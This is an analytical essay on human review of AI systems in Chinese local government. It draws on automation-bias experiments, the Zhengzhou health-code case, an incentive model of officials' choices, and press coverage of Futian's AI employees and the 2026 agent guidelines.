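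Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc's *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands. Participants considered a hypothetical personnel decision with advice from either an algorithm or a human expert, along with other information that contradicted it. The first experiment had 605 participants, the second 904, and the third 1,345 civil servants. Participants followed the algorithm no more than they followed the expert in all three experiments.

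This is good evidence against the idea that officials defer to algorithms more than to people. It is less reassuring about human review, because people may also defer too much to human experts. In the second experiment, participants were more likely to follow advice that matched stereotypes about a group, whether it came from an algorithm or a person. The civil servants did not show this pattern. They took part soon after a scandal in which the Dutch tax authorities had wrongly accused many families of childcare benefit fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. The researchers suggest that the scandal had made the civil servants more alert to bias.

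Friso Selten, Marcel Robeer and Stephan Grimmelikhuijsen tested 124 Dutch police officers for *'Just like I thought'* (2023). The officers trusted and followed AI recommendations that agreed with their own professional judgment, and explanations of the recommendations made no difference to their trust. They would probably catch a recommendation that struck them as absurd, but would be much less likely to catch an error that matched what they already believed, such as a warning about a resident whom the station had long regarded as a troublemaker.

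The effects were much larger when specialists worked through a series of cases and some of the advice was wrong. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to assess 50 breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The suggestions were correct for the first ten scans and wrong for 12 of the other 40. The least experienced radiologists classified about 80% of scans correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. Among the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82% to 46%.

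Reading scans is very different from handling noise complaints, and 27 is a small sample. But the order of events resembles what happens in an office when a new system works well for its first few weeks and staff learn to trust it. Experience reduced the problem but did not remove it. Contract workers who stay in one post for years may therefore be better at noticing a bad local recommendation than an official who arrived last month, even if the official is the guardian.

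The Dutch results suggest that officials don't automatically believe a machine, while the radiologist results show that even trained people can accept its mistakes. The difference is probably partly due to the task. A survey participant sees one decision, with an obvious warning and no other cases waiting, whereas an official in a Chinese office may see hundreds of mostly correct recommendations and must also consider superiors' reactions and the risk of blame. The experiments show that careful review is possible under good conditions, but they give little reason to expect it when reviewers are hurried and rarely see an error.

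A department could test its reviewers with few resources by inserting a few past cases with known errors into the day's work and counting how many they caught. It would stop these cases before they affected anyone. Airport security uses a similar method when it projects images of weapons onto X-rays of ordinary luggage. The department would learn far more about how well its staff review cases from this test than from a guardian's name in a register.

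### When the official causes the harm

All of this assumes that officials want to prevent errors. In Henan province in 2022, officials deliberately used a digital system to cause harm.

That spring, several small rural banks in the province stopped customers from withdrawing their savings. In June, depositors trying to reach Zhengzhou, the provincial capital, to demand their money found that their health codes had turned red. The codes were part of China's pandemic controls. A red one was supposed to indicate a risk of infection, and it barred its holder from public transport and most public places.

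Zhengzhou's discipline inspection authorities announced on 22 June that 1,317 depositors had received red codes. Of these, 446 had scanned a location code after arriving in the city. The other 871, about two-thirds of the total, were outside Zhengzhou and had scanned pictures of the city's codes that other people had sent them.

The authorities imposed disciplinary penalties, not criminal ones, on five people. They found that two senior officials in the social-control section of the city's epidemic command had ordered the red codes without authorisation. One lost both Party and government posts, and the other received a serious Party warning and a demotion. Three others who had helped carry out the order received demerits.

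Human control in this case fully met the usual definition, because people understood the system, changed its output and could have stopped it at any time. A rule that an official must confirm each red code would not have helped the depositors, because the officials in charge wanted the codes to be red. Critics can fairly conclude that official control protects the government from problems with its software but does not stop the government from misusing that software against citizens. Giving officials more discretion may even make abuse easier.

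However, the investigators had people to punish because they could trace the order to the two officials who gave it. If a model had learned, unnoticed, to give red codes to people who complained about banks, each office might have blamed the data or the supplier. Futian's rule has a similar advantage because it makes a named person responsible before anything goes wrong.

The reply is right about punishment, but punishment came after the depositors had lost their freedom to travel. It also depended on the authorities being willing to investigate their own officials, and they did so only after the red codes had caused widespread public anger. A named guardian could even make a wider investigation less likely if superiors can present the guardian's approval as the whole explanation.

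To protect against deliberate misuse, someone outside the office would need to be able to see and reverse the decision. For the health codes, a separate health authority could have been required to confirm evidence of infection before a code turned red, with a record that neither office could alter. A second official who reports to the same superior would have been a weaker safeguard, since the three people who helped carry out the order in Zhengzhou did not stop it. Depositors also needed a quick way to challenge a red code, which depends more on citizens' legal remedies than on software design.

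## Why officials may gain more from deployment than from review

Officials may have more incentive to expand AI than to control it. Launching a system gives them something to show superiors, but if they check its output carefully, they may only be able to show that nothing went wrong, which a careless but lucky colleague can also show. Economists have a standard model of such situations, which also helps identify when this claim would fail.

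### A model of the official's choice

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) considers an employer (the "principal") who wants a worker (the "agent") to do several tasks. The principal sees only signals of the agent's effort, and some signals are more accurate than others. One of the paper's examples is a school that pays teachers according to test scores. The teachers may spend more time on the basic skills that tests measure and less on encouraging curiosity. Rewards therefore affect how people divide their attention as well as how hard they work.

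In the simplest version of the model, the tasks compete for the same hours. If the principal can measure only one task, rewarding it takes hours away from the other. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that when the unmeasured task is essential, the principal does best to pay a fixed wage with no bonus. The proof assumes that people will do some work without a bonus, which seems reasonable for civil servants.

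In a more general version, the best bonus for the measured task depends largely on this quantity:

B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂ ÷ C₂₂)

If deployment is the measured task and review the unmeasured one, B₁ is the value to superiors of a little more deployment, and B₂ is the value of a little more review. The C terms describe how burdensome effort is for the official, and the fraction C₁₂ ÷ C₂₂ is the amount of review lost for each extra unit of deployment. When that loss is large, the bonus for deployment should be small. But if deployment makes review easier, for example because the new system shows each draft beside the original complaint, the fraction can be negative, and a larger bonus would then make sense.

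The following example applies this reasoning to a district official, using invented numbers. It also includes blame for errors and the option of not using AI.

The official has 40 hours a month for AI work. Each hour of deployment earns three appraisal points and produces four errors that affect residents. Each hour of review catches three errors, but one error in four is impossible to catch. If superiors hear of an uncaught error and trace it to the official, the official loses 50 points. The chance of this is 0.5% for each uncaught error, so the official loses an average of 0.25 points per uncaught error.

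An official who spends all 40 hours on deployment gains 120 points and loses 40 for the 160 uncaught errors, for a net score of 80. An official who spends 20 hours on deployment and 20 on review gains 60 points and loses five for the 20 uncaught errors, for a net score of 55. The official does better by skipping review, although residents suffer eight times as many errors.

| Situation | 40 hours of deployment | 20 hours of each | No AI work | Best choice for the official |
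|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 80 | 55 | 0 | Deploy without review |
| Chance of blame rises to 2% per error | −40 | 40 | 0 | Deploy and review |
| Chance of blame rises to 8% per error | −520 | −20 | 0 | Avoid AI |
| Reward for deployment falls to 1.5 points an hour | 20 | 25 | 0 | Deploy and review |
| Auditors award 2 points for each hour of review | 80 | 95 | 0 | Deploy and review |

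A moderate risk of blame makes the official careful, but a high risk makes the official avoid AI altogether. Halving the reward for deployment also leads the official to review, even though review earns no more than before. As Holmstrom and Milgrom point out, a principal can encourage one task by rewarding competing tasks less.

They also discuss two remedies that do not require a better measure of review. The principal can impose constraints, such as a ban on launching a system until someone has checked a sample of its output. The principal can also assign the tasks that are easy to measure to one person and the rest to another. A reviewer with no deployment targets would have less reason to hurry.

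### Does visible performance lead to promotion?

The model assumes that visible achievements help an official's career. Many economists have thought so, describing promotion in China as a tournament won by the officials whose local economies grow fastest. *Incentives for Officials in China*, from Fudan University's School of Economics, argues more broadly that the central government turns its goals into measurable indicators and links them tightly to promotion.

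The evidence for the promotion tournament is mixed. Su and Tao, in *Meritocracy or Patronage?*, studied provincial officials from 1978 to 2020 and found that economic performance did not improve their chances of promotion, while past work ties with central leaders did. They also argue that other researchers have misunderstood cadre evaluation. Work achievement is only one of its five dimensions, and final ratings depend on the opinions of peers, subordinates and superiors. The Party does not formally link these ratings to promotion.

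The evidence linking economic growth to promotion is also weak for cities. In *Replicating the literature on meritocratic promotion in China* (2021), Michael Wiebe found no correlation between the two among prefecture leaders. He then re-examined the main papers that had reported a link and found that their results depended on data errors or did not hold up under reasonable changes to the analysis.

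Performance may matter more for promotion at lower levels of government. Wiebe's *Essays in Chinese political economy* reports some evidence that county leaders are promoted on merit. *Do networks or performance impact the promotion of Chinese officials?* cites a 2018 study by Landry, Lü and Duan, which similarly found that performance helped county officials but not those in prefectures or provinces. County leaders are closer to street offices and hotline centres, but still far above the people who read an AI system's output.

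At the higher, provincial level, however, Jia, Kudamatsu and Seim found in *Complementary Roles of Connections and Performance in Political Selection in China* that leaders whose provinces grew faster were more likely to be promoted between 1993 and 2009, especially if they had connections to top politicians. *Time Is Power* (2020) also criticises the usual method of studying one promotion at a time, because a single promotion seldom determines a career.

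Research on how officials carry out central policies is more relevant to AI than research on growth. *Laboratories of Autocracy* (Luo, Wang and Yang, 2025) uses 3.7 million government documents to trace 115,679 policies between 2004 and 2020. Over the whole period, 82% of the policies in local governments' portfolios began as local initiatives. After 2013, however, promotion went to the officials who most actively implemented central policies rather than those who pioneered new policies.

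According to a later summary by Luo, Wang and Yang (2026), an increase of one standard deviation in local innovation improved an official's promotion prospects by about 8% before 2013. That advantage has since disappeared, and officials now gain a similar one by complying quickly and thoroughly with central orders.

AI Plus is a central policy, so these results suggest that carrying it out may help an official's career. Officials might expect the same credit for following the rule that AI may only assist them, which is also central policy, but they may find it harder to show that they have complied. A city can announce a new hotline assistant in one line of its annual work report, but a claim that operators read every draft carefully is hard to prove and sounds like ordinary work.

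Officials' reported results may also matter more for promotion than their actual results. *The Limits of Meritocracy* found that mayors' own reports of their success in enforcing the one-child policy predicted their promotion, while a measure that nobody had manipulated did not. The study concludes that the government wanted to reward merit but underestimated how hard performance was to verify. *China's Local Policymakers' Strategic Adaptation to Political Centralization* (2024), from the Foreign Policy Research Institute, an American think tank, similarly notes that superiors often made promotion decisions without accurate information.

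Nobody seems to have published a study of whether AI projects lead to promotion. The closest evidence is Hangzhou's practice of counting data uploads in annual appraisals. It shows that superiors can make a digital task matter to an official's career, but uploading data is different from running an AI system well.

### Whether rewards draw effort away from other tasks

Pollution control in China provides good evidence that officials divide their effort according to what their superiors measure. *Hybrid Contracts, Multitasking, and Incentives* (Cao, Weng and colleagues, 2023) studied cities whose officials had to meet a minimum air-quality standard while facing strong incentives for economic growth. Once a city was certain to meet the standard, its air became significantly worse.

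When a city was certain to miss the target, its air quality tended to improve, perhaps because officials wanted to limit the consequences. The improvement was weaker in cities under more pressure to grow. A minimum standard for checking AI output might have similar limits. If superiors required staff to check 5% of an AI system's output, staff might stop there, even in a month when the system was making unusual mistakes.

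Enforcement of water pollution rules followed a similar pattern. According to UChicago's *Using Political Incentives to Fight Pollution is Costly and Inefficient*, local officials were stricter with firms that the central government tracked, while other firms continued to pollute. If superiors audited only a city's hotline, officials might likewise review carefully there and much less in the benefits office.

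Workplace safety resembles review even more closely, because success means that accidents do not happen. *GDP or Life?*, a study of city leaders' promotion incentives and workplace accidents, describes mayors' evaluations as centred on growth, with little attention to safety unless there has been a major accident. A mayor who spends money on preventing small accidents may therefore get no credit.

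*When Less Is More* (2026) examines a company that required employees to make 200 queries to an AI assistant. Many more employees tried the tool, but there was also substantial gaming of the target. The researchers could not see whether employees used the answers. Chongqing's adoption target could have the same problem if the city measures it by counting users or queries. The study doesn't conclude that firms should always set lower targets, since the requirement did get people to try the assistant.

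These studies make it plausible that rewards for deployment reduce review, but none of them measures this. Such rewards could also increase review in some offices. For example, software that transcribes calls may give a hotline operator more time to check where each complaint should go, unless the centre uses the saved time to handle more calls.

### Short terms, rivalry and public declarations

Officials often leave before the results of their policies are clear. *Accountability and Motivation* (2020) puts the typical term in a local post at less than three years and argues that short terms encourage "face innovation", or reform for the sake of appearances. A city can connect a chatbot to its website within weeks, so the official who launches it is likely to get the credit. Problems such as outdated rules in the database, or staff who have forgotten how to do the work themselves, may not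 appear until a successor takes over.

Short terms have less effect on officials' incentive to prevent sudden failures, because a data leak or an offensive answer can happen in a system's first week, while the official who approved the system is still in office.

A successor also has less to gain from looking after a predecessor's project. Luo and colleagues found that the rate at which other places adopted a policy fell by about 40% immediately after its creator left office, which suggests that officials actively promote their own policies. A new leader might get some credit for replacing a predecessor's chatbot, but probably less for correcting its mistakes.

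Competition to be first also favours quick launches. *Govt bodies seek deep integration with AI tech* (Jiang, Li and Yuan, February 2025) described local governments as "racing" to adopt AI and Guangzhou as a pioneer in using DeepSeek on a government network. A city that spent six more months testing the model could have avoided some mistakes but would have lost its claim to be early.

This race is consistent with the finding that innovation no longer helps officials win promotion, because a city can be among the first to carry out a central policy without inventing anything. Central support also makes copying safer for officials. Without that support, they might avoid a rival city's policy because its success would help their competitor. Luo and colleagues found that officials worry less about this when the policy comes from above.

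Fang, Li and Lu, in *Decoding China's Industrial Policies*, also find that local governments complied more with central policy from 2013. Copying can have drawbacks. *Mapping Two Decades of China's Industrial Policies*, a summary of their research by Stanford University's SCCEI, reports that firms in "follower" cities had lower revenues, profits and productivity. An enquiry chatbot may be easier to copy than an industry, since residents ask many of the same questions everywhere. A model that assigns complaints is riskier to copy, because cities divide responsibilities between departments differently.

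Leaders' speeches add to the pressure. In 2025, after Xi Jinping addressed a Politburo study session on AI, officials in Zhejiang, Jilin and Shandong held special meetings to carry out his instructions. Lingua Sinica's *Directing AI* explains that such a public show of agreement is called *biaotai* (表态). Zhejiang's Party secretary, Wang Hao, promised to build up computing power and speed up AI Plus. Xi had called for "self-controlled" hardware and software, but he meant independent of foreign suppliers, so a province could support this kind of control without checking any AI output.

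An Wei, the Party chief of Zhengzhou, similarly urged senior officials to master models such as DeepSeek and make full use of AI in decision-making, according to The Star's *Local officials in China told to use DeepSeek AI to help them* (2025). The local political research department gave its staff a training manual that presented AI as an aid to the department's work of advising on city decisions. If staff do not check what the model produces, its mistakes could reach city leaders as the department's advice.

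### Local AI companies

Many cities also want their AI companies to succeed. *Unpacking the State-Private Nexus in China's AI Development Path* (Cheng and Lim, 2025) describes how local governments offer these companies subsidies, tax breaks and grants. State investors usually hold minority stakes and influence strategy through board seats and preferred shares, while private managers run the business. A government may therefore be a company's investor, regulator and customer at once.

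When a city uses a local company's product, the company gains experience and a customer it can mention to others. Shenzhen also gives awards to developers whose products its departments already use. Careful review, however, may produce a record of errors that embarrasses both the city and the company. But companies can learn from corrections, and a supplier that hopes to sell to 20 cities has good reason to fix errors that the first city finds.

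Cheng and Lim do not examine human review, and they argue that local governments do not simply give companies whatever they want. Contracts and regulations, for example, strictly limit the use of government data. SCCEI reports that cities tend to support industries in which they already have an advantage, so the wish to support local industry is probably stronger in Shenzhen or Hangzhou than in a poor county. That wish cannot explain much of the enthusiasm for DeepSeek in places where neither DeepSeek nor its partners have any business.

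### What grassroots officials told interviewers

Lin and Wang's interviews, mainly about Hangzhou's city brain, give some idea of how officials see digital projects. The interviews took place between June 2020 and May 2022, before large models became common, and many interviewees were reluctant to discuss stability and social control.

A staff member at the city brain's command centre said officials give priority to serious traffic accidents because people may protest outside the police bureau if emergency services respond late or families do not receive compensation. Media reports of such a protest would damage the city government's image. Inefficient services rarely cause protests on that scale. In a later interview, a staff member at the centre said officials lost appraisal points during the pandemic if they failed to suppress rumours or track infected people.

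Lin and Wang conclude that officials use the city brain mainly for matters that affect stability and pay less attention to people's daily lives. Part of their evidence is that Hangzhou had special teams for policing and disease control but none devoted to livelihoods. This evidence is not very convincing, because they also list teams for health care and environmental protection, and the city brain alerted social workers when an old person living alone suddenly used much less electricity.

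The interviews support the idea that officials pay attention to what their superiors score. But they show how much officials fear unrest, which could make them more careful with AI. Lin and Wang do not report asking whether anyone checked the city brain's output or what happened to staff who disagreed with it.

The command centre's staff also gave a less political reason for slow progress. Programmers could write software to ease rush-hour traffic because the transport department knew what it needed. They struggled with social management policies such as social credit because officials had not yet decided how to score people or what the punishments would be. An AI system may remain limited because nobody has settled the rules it should apply, regardless of what officials hope to gain from it.

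### Why officials might hold back

Officials may also avoid AI because a serious failure could end their careers. Suppose a department head is deciding whether a model should assess disputed benefit claims. A successful launch might give the department head a line in the annual work report. But the model could leak residents' records, produce a politically forbidden answer, or wrongly reject a group of claims and bring angry families to government offices. Another year without AI is unlikely to have such serious consequences.

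On this account, officials wait for other cities to try AI first and keep their own use to drafting, enquiries and other minor tasks. If they do use it for something important, they check its output closely because their own names are on the decision. Fear of blame would then make up for many of the gaps in the central rules.

Some evidence fits the view that officials are cautious about deploying AI. Thome found in March 2025 that government use of AI was still largely limited to services for residents and businesses. But she noted that many areas lacked the computing power and energy for rapid adoption, which could also explain the limited use. The State Council's request for tolerance of failed trials suggests that central leaders thought officials would otherwise be too cautious.

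Some official texts also urged caution about AI. In March 2025, Langfang Daily, a city Party newspaper, warned readers against depending on it, according to the Jamestown Foundation. Six months earlier, the first version of the national AI safety framework had advised government departments not to rely exclusively on AI for decisions. An anxious official could cite either text as a reason to delay using AI.

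Officials fear some errors more than others. Their superiors will quickly hear about a protest or a leak of secret documents, but usually not about a noise complaint sent to the wrong department. FPRI notes that researchers have identified problems in monitoring local officials and applying negative incentives to them. Officials might therefore strictly control what a chatbot says about politics but pay little attention to how often it gives the wrong opening hours for a clinic.

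Fear of blame can increase the use of AI. In March 2025 Elephant News, a provincial state-run outlet, asked DeepSeek to explain the significance of a tax case against Sima Nan, a well-known nationalist commentator, and published the answer word for word without analysis. The Jamestown Foundation argues that some journalists use DeepSeek this way to avoid personal responsibility for sensitive subjects. An official could similarly defend an unpopular decision by pointing to an AI system's recommendation. Journalists and officials face different risks, so this is only indirect evidence about government offices.

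### The reviewer as someone to blame

Rules that name a responsible person, such as Futian's guardian rule, prevent an official from simply blaming the machine. They also let the official's superior blame the official. Holmstrom and Milgrom's analysis supports clear responsibility, since in their model each task should belong to just one agent. But the person responsible for review might not be the one who decides how many systems to launch or how many outputs need checking.

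The invented example shows how this could weaken review. Suppose a department head faces a 2% chance of blame for each uncaught error. The head then does best to spend half of the 40 available hours on review. Next, the head appoints a guardian, and in three out of four cases superiors accept the guardian's signature as a full explanation for the error. The head's own risk falls to 0.5% per error, so spending all 40 hours on deployment is again the best choice. The guardian now has to deal with 160 errors a month, with no time allotted for it.

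A guardian in this position might check each output slowly and annoy colleagues who are waiting for it, or confirm everything quickly and hope that nothing serious happens. Notes showing that a check took place may protect the guardian in an investigation, but they do not help a resident if the check was poor.

The outcome depends partly on who appoints the reviewer, which in Futian is the department that uses the system. Appointing someone from another department, with time set aside for review and no stake in the launch, would be closer to the separation of jobs that Holmstrom and Milgrom recommend. But that reviewer might know less about the work, and a small county may not have anyone to spare.

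Superiors cannot always pass the blame down. In the Zhengzhou health-code case, the heaviest penalties went to the two senior officials behind the order. But that abuse was deliberate. When a model makes an ordinary mistake and a reviewer has signed off on it, investigators may be less willing to look beyond the reviewer.

### Telling the two accounts apart

Officials who mainly want credit that helps their careers are likely to launch AI systems soon after a leader's speech or early in their own terms, while those who mainly fear blame are likely to wait for central guidance and other cities' results. The adoption of DeepSeek supports the first prediction, since at least 72 local governments had deployed it about seven months before the central guidelines on large models appeared.

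The tasks officials chose give more support to the view that they are cautious. An official who wanted credit at little risk would start with enquiries and drafting, much as many cities did. Since then, some cities have sought or introduced AI for more serious work, including Shanghai's software for recognising threats by callers and the Beijing development area's agent for enforcement cases. But this is not clear evidence that officials have become bolder, because a hotline manager who fears punishment for missing a threat may see the software as protection.

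Researchers could compare officials at different stages of their careers to learn whether career rewards are the main reason they launch AI systems. If so, ambitious leaders with several possible promotions ahead should launch more systems than those close to retirement, and should be more likely to abandon a predecessor's system in favour of their own. Luo and colleagues have used changes of leadership to study how policies spread, and a similar method could work for AI projects, but their data end in 2020, before the recent expansion.

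Officials' response to Xi's July 2026 speech is another test, because the speech stressed human control. If officials simply repeat a leader's latest priorities out of loyalty, provincial leaders should have held meetings about review and told departments to report on it. If they mainly promised more AI, that would suggest they expect more credit for expanding its use. Meetings alone would not prove much, so it would be more useful to check whether departments then gave reviewers extra time.

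A scandal over an AI system in one city would also help show what motivates officials elsewhere. Officials who fear blame would likely suspend similar systems or check them more closely, even if their own had caused no trouble. Those who care mainly about launching new systems would likely do little unless a superior ordered them to. There does not yet seem to be a published comparison of how Chinese cities responded to the same AI failure.

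Records of corrections could provide the best evidence, if cities kept and published them for each kind of task. If officials often corrected AI on politically sensitive answers but rarely on ordinary complaints, even though independent checks found similar error rates in both, that would suggest they review it carefully when a mistake could hurt them and much less carefully when it would only hurt a resident.

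## What the media report and what they leave out

A new AI system does little for an official's career unless superiors hear about it, and they may hear about it through the news. China's Party-controlled media also show officials which kinds of project the leadership favours. If journalists cover launches and ignore the checks that should follow, they could strengthen the incentive to expand AI use. Coverage of two events, Futian's launch of its AI employees in 2025 and the release of the agent guidelines in 2026, only partly supports this suspicion.

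### How publicity can spread a project

In the usual account, a district launches a system and releases impressive figures, which Party newspapers publish. Leaders elsewhere read the story and ask their own departments for something similar.

Governments plan for this publicity. In April 2025 the office of Guangdong's leading group on AI and robotics published a list of 30 kinds of AI use in manufacturing, education, health care and safety. Its notice, *关于发布“人工智能+”应用场景（第一批）的通知* (2025), instructed the departments in charge of each sector to select and publish typical cases, and promised help with publicity. The Cyberspace Administration of China's October 2025 guidelines on large models also have a clause on promoting typical cases and guiding public expectations. The agent guidelines, in a bilingual version from the newsletter Sinocism, rely on the "demonstration effects" of typical uses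 and advise starting with the easy ones.

Chinese cities often announce that they are ahead of others in adopting AI. In February 2025, 海峡都市报 (2025), a Fujian newspaper, collected several of these announcements on one page. According to them, Shenzhen was the first city in Guangdong to offer DeepSeek throughout its government on a cloud built with domestic technology, Ganzhou was the first prefecture-level city in Jiangxi to deploy it for government work, and Wuxi was ahead of the rest of Jiangsu in deploying the full-size model. Each city was compared only with others in its own province, and some of the announcements came from the cities' own social media accounts.

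Launches are also much easier to film than a clerk comparing a draft with a recorded call. Global Times' *Humanoid robots and DeepSeek AI employees deployed in Shenzhen* (2025) covered Futian's software together with a 1.38-metre robot that inspected streets in a grid worker's uniform. Another robot, playing a police officer, waved to the crowd.

But publicity can also spread safeguards. In *"AI公务员"叩响政务变革之门*, a commentary for Shanghai's Xinmin Evening News, Pan Gaofeng (2025) called Futian's rules the highlight of the whole reform. Pan praised the guardians, the provision for people to intervene in key decisions and the limits on where AI may be used. Pan expected more cities to copy the model.

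Pan also worried about privacy, bias, dependence on AI and old people who struggle with technology. A customer-service worker had told Pan about asking an elderly caller to go back to the "desktop", then hearing the caller walk to a table. A mayor who read this column could have copied either Futian's software or its rules.

### Futian's AI employees and their guardians

Coverage of the Futian launch is a rough test of what journalists consider worth reporting. The guardian rule was already five months old at the launch, so they could have mentioned it from the first day. The sample is 15 reports found through web searches, four in Chinese and 11 in English. The dated ones appeared between 17 February and 2 April 2025.

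All 15 reports describe the AI employees, and 11 mention them in the headline, sometimes as "AI civil servants" or "public servants". No headline mentions a guardian. Eight reports mention the guardian in the text, though some use the term "human supervisor" instead. The eight include two China Daily articles, one of which is *AI 'employees' help streamline city services* (Wang, 2025), and a piece for personnel managers, Human Resources Online's *Shenzhen Futian launches its first cohort of 70 DeepSeek-powered AI ‘employees’*.

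The other seven do not mention the guardian, although four touch on control in other ways. Global Times' *Shenzhen Futian launches DeepSeek-based AI employees and first national AI governance regulations* (2025) put the district's rules in the headline but described them only in general terms. People's Daily's *AI technology boosts efficiency of government services in China* (2025) quoted a Futian official on human oversight and also described AI as progressively replacing manual work in regulatory enforcement. Xinhua's *Chinese cities embrace DeepSeek-powered services to accelerate smart governance* (2025) ended with a scholar's warning against over-reliance. Shenzhen Daily's *DeepSeek-powered services accelerate smart governance* (2025) reused most of the Xinhua text.

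The remaining three are the Global Times story about robots, Zhu Qing's *Shenzhen launches 70 DeepSeek-powered AI employees* and Pandaily's *Chinese City Shenzhen Introduced “AI Civil Servants”*. None of them covers who is responsible for the software's mistakes.

| Report | AI employees in headline | Guardian in text | Other detail on control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xinhua, in Zhoushan Evening News | Yes | Yes | Scholar calls human review indispensable |
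| Xinhua and Red Star News, in Modern Express | Yes | Yes | Guardian in a subheading |
| Pan, in Xinmin Evening News | Yes | Yes | Praises the rules |
| 海峡都市报 | Yes | Yes | Subheading: AI cannot decide alone |
| Wang, in China Daily | Yes | Yes | Scholar wants human discretion kept |
| Ma, in China Daily | No | Yes | Mentions biased results and hallucinations |
| Sixth Tone | Yes | Yes | AI assists and does not replace staff |
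| Human Resources Online | Yes | Yes | Mentions the rules |
| Global Times, on the rules | Yes | No | Rules in the headline |
| Global Times, on robots | Yes | No | None |
| Zhu Qing, in Shine | Yes | No | None |
| Pandaily | Yes | No | None |
| People's Daily, in English | No | No | One quotation on oversight |
| Xinhua, in English | No | No | Warning against over-reliance |
| Shenzhen Daily | No | No | Same warning |

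The guardian has not been neglected, appearing in just over half the reports and in all four in Chinese, which local officials are more likely to read. Wang's article also ran on the front page of China Daily's print edition.

However, reports often mentioned the guardian because people were worried about jobs. 海峡都市报 asked in its headline whether "AI civil servants" would take people's "iron rice bowls", meaning secure state jobs, and printed DeepSeek's answer, which was that they would not necessarily do so. Modern Express mentioned the guardian in a subheading that begins with the question of whether AI will replace human employees. Wang and Ma also mentioned the guardian where Gao Zeng of Futian's data bureau was answering the same concern. Readers could learn from this coverage that people would keep their jobs, but they could learn very little about how those people would check the software.

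More of the reports repeat the district's performance figures than mention the guardian. Fourteen of the 15 reports say that the software processes or formats documents with more than 95% accuracy, and 13 say that it cuts the time spent checking documents by 90%. Software may be good at checking margins and headings, and the 90% figure does not measure how long a guardian spends on an output. Still, an official elsewhere who reads these reports will learn that spending less time on checking counts as a success.

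Some reporters asked little about the numbers, as another popular figure shows. The district announced that it had cut a task from five days to minutes, but reports differ on what the task was. In Wang's article, it is producing a government circular. In Sixth Tone, it is customised document preparation, and in Xinhua's English report, it is customising "tailored administrative services". The Chinese phrase, 个性化定制生成时间, is itself vague. None of the 15 reports cites an independent test of any of the figures.

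The sample is small and depends on what search engines found. Two pairs of reports share much of their text, and several others draw on the same official statement. The sample includes no Chinese-language article from People's Daily, no television and none of the internal bulletins that leaders read. It therefore cannot show the balance of praise and criticism in Chinese news about AI, which would require a much larger sample of reporting in Chinese.

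### Short summaries of the agent guidelines

Brief official reports on the May 2026 agent guidelines gave less attention to human control. Xinhua's English summary includes the 19 typical uses and the principle of "safety and controllability", but omits the users' final say over what an agent does. People's Daily Online and The Peninsula, a newspaper in Qatar, reprinted the summary. *China issues guidelines to regulate, promote AI agents* (Yang, 2026), published in China Daily, gives much the same outline and also omits the users' final say.

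The omission may not be deliberate. The summaries follow the four main parts of the guidelines, and the provision on decision authority is the sixth numbered item, under a subheading on product principles. An editor in a hurry will keep the main headings and a number such as 19, but may leave out which decisions belong to a person because explaining that takes at least another sentence.

Lack of space does not fully explain the omissions. City News Service's *China Unveils First Comprehensive AI Agent Regulations* took only a few short sentences to tell readers in Shanghai that users keep the final decision and can see what the agent does. But it applied the 70% adoption target to agents alone, when the target also covers smart terminals.

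Translation also changed the meaning of one of the risks. In the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development* (2026), an official of the regulator listed privacy leaks, unauthorised actions and 行为失控 (loss of control over an agent's behaviour). Xi used the same word, 失控, in July. In *China to Promote Innovative Development of AI Agents*, an English article for Science and Technology Daily, Tang (2026) called the third risk "behavioral malfunction". That sounds like a fault for the supplier to repair, and it loses the question of who was supposed to be in charge, which "loss of control" raises.

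Publications for companies and their lawyers focused more on control. The law firm Hogan Lovells' newsletter *The month in 5 bytes* (2026) called the boundaries of decision-making authority a key regulatory development. The regulatory news service MLex's *China unveils first national framework for AI agents with tiered oversight* (2026) put oversight in the headline. The business magazine Caixin's *China Issues Guidelines to Standardize AI Agent Development* (2026) opened with standards and the 70% target. Lawyers have a reason to read as far as the sixth item because they need to know who may be liable.

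These reports are all in English, so they are poor evidence of what Chinese officials learned about the guidelines. Officials can read the full text, and Chinese newspapers may have covered it differently. The comparison mainly shows that an accurate summary can leave out human control without anyone intending to hide it.

### What grassroots officials were told after Xi's speech

Zhu Liping's July 2026 commentary, *善用AI为基层治理提效升温*, turned Xi's speech into practical advice for local officials. Six days after the speech, a news site in Inner Mongolia reprinted it from People's Tribune Online, the website of a magazine that People's Daily publishes. Zhu began with Xi's call for AI to be secure, reliable and controllable, and his comparison of AI to a fine horse that should run both fast and steadily. Zhu did not quote Xi's insistence that AI must always remain under human control.

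Two of Zhu's three main paragraphs are about using more AI. In the first, Zhu urged officials to get over their fear of the technology, study it regularly and find uses for it in grid management, public services and maintaining stability. In the second, Zhu wanted them to use AI to sort residents' requests, shorten approvals and monitor safety hazards and disputes. The word 精准 ("precise" or "precisely") occurs five times in these two paragraphs, but Zhu never mentioned that an AI system might be wrong.

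In the commentary's third paragraph, on security, Zhu treated control mostly as data protection. Zhu wanted officials to manage data properly, protect residents' information and prevent leaks and misuse. Zhu also told them to keep strictly to the limits on AI use and treat technology as an aid to their duties, which fits the rule of supportive positioning. But Zhu named only data risks and gave no advice on checking AI recommendations or rejecting bad ones.

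Data protection is a reasonable concern for offices that hold so much personal information. *China's Agentic AI Controversy* (Sacks, 2026) describes China's wider debate about AI agents as an urgent one about data privacy and security. But protecting data does not ensure that a person checks what the software does with it.

Keeping data secure can make it easier for officials to use AI more widely. Xi Wei, a data official in Shenzhen's Longgang district, told reporters that running DeepSeek on local machines keeps government data inside the government's own network. Xinhua and Red Star News reported that officials can then confidently give the model data to analyse.

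The commentary is a small piece of evidence that Party writers could cite Xi on control and still mainly encourage officials to adopt AI, but one commentary cannot represent the whole response to the speech.

### Criticism in the Chinese press

Chinese newspapers publish criticism of how officials use AI. In *不能依靠AI当“笔杆子”*, a commentary in Sichuan Daily on 18 November, Xie Lin (2026) objected to officials who let AI write their reports. Some have a finished report before they begin their research, and recommendations before they identify the problems. Xie called this a new kind of formalism, the Party's term for work done for appearances.

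Xie was happy for AI to collect material, fix formatting and prepare first drafts. But officials who use a text without checking it may pass on false information and invented examples, and one mistake can lead to others. In the longer term, Xie worried that officials would lose the ability to think for themselves. In Xie's view, officials come to understand a local problem by writing a report on it, and they miss that thinking if they leave all the writing to a machine.

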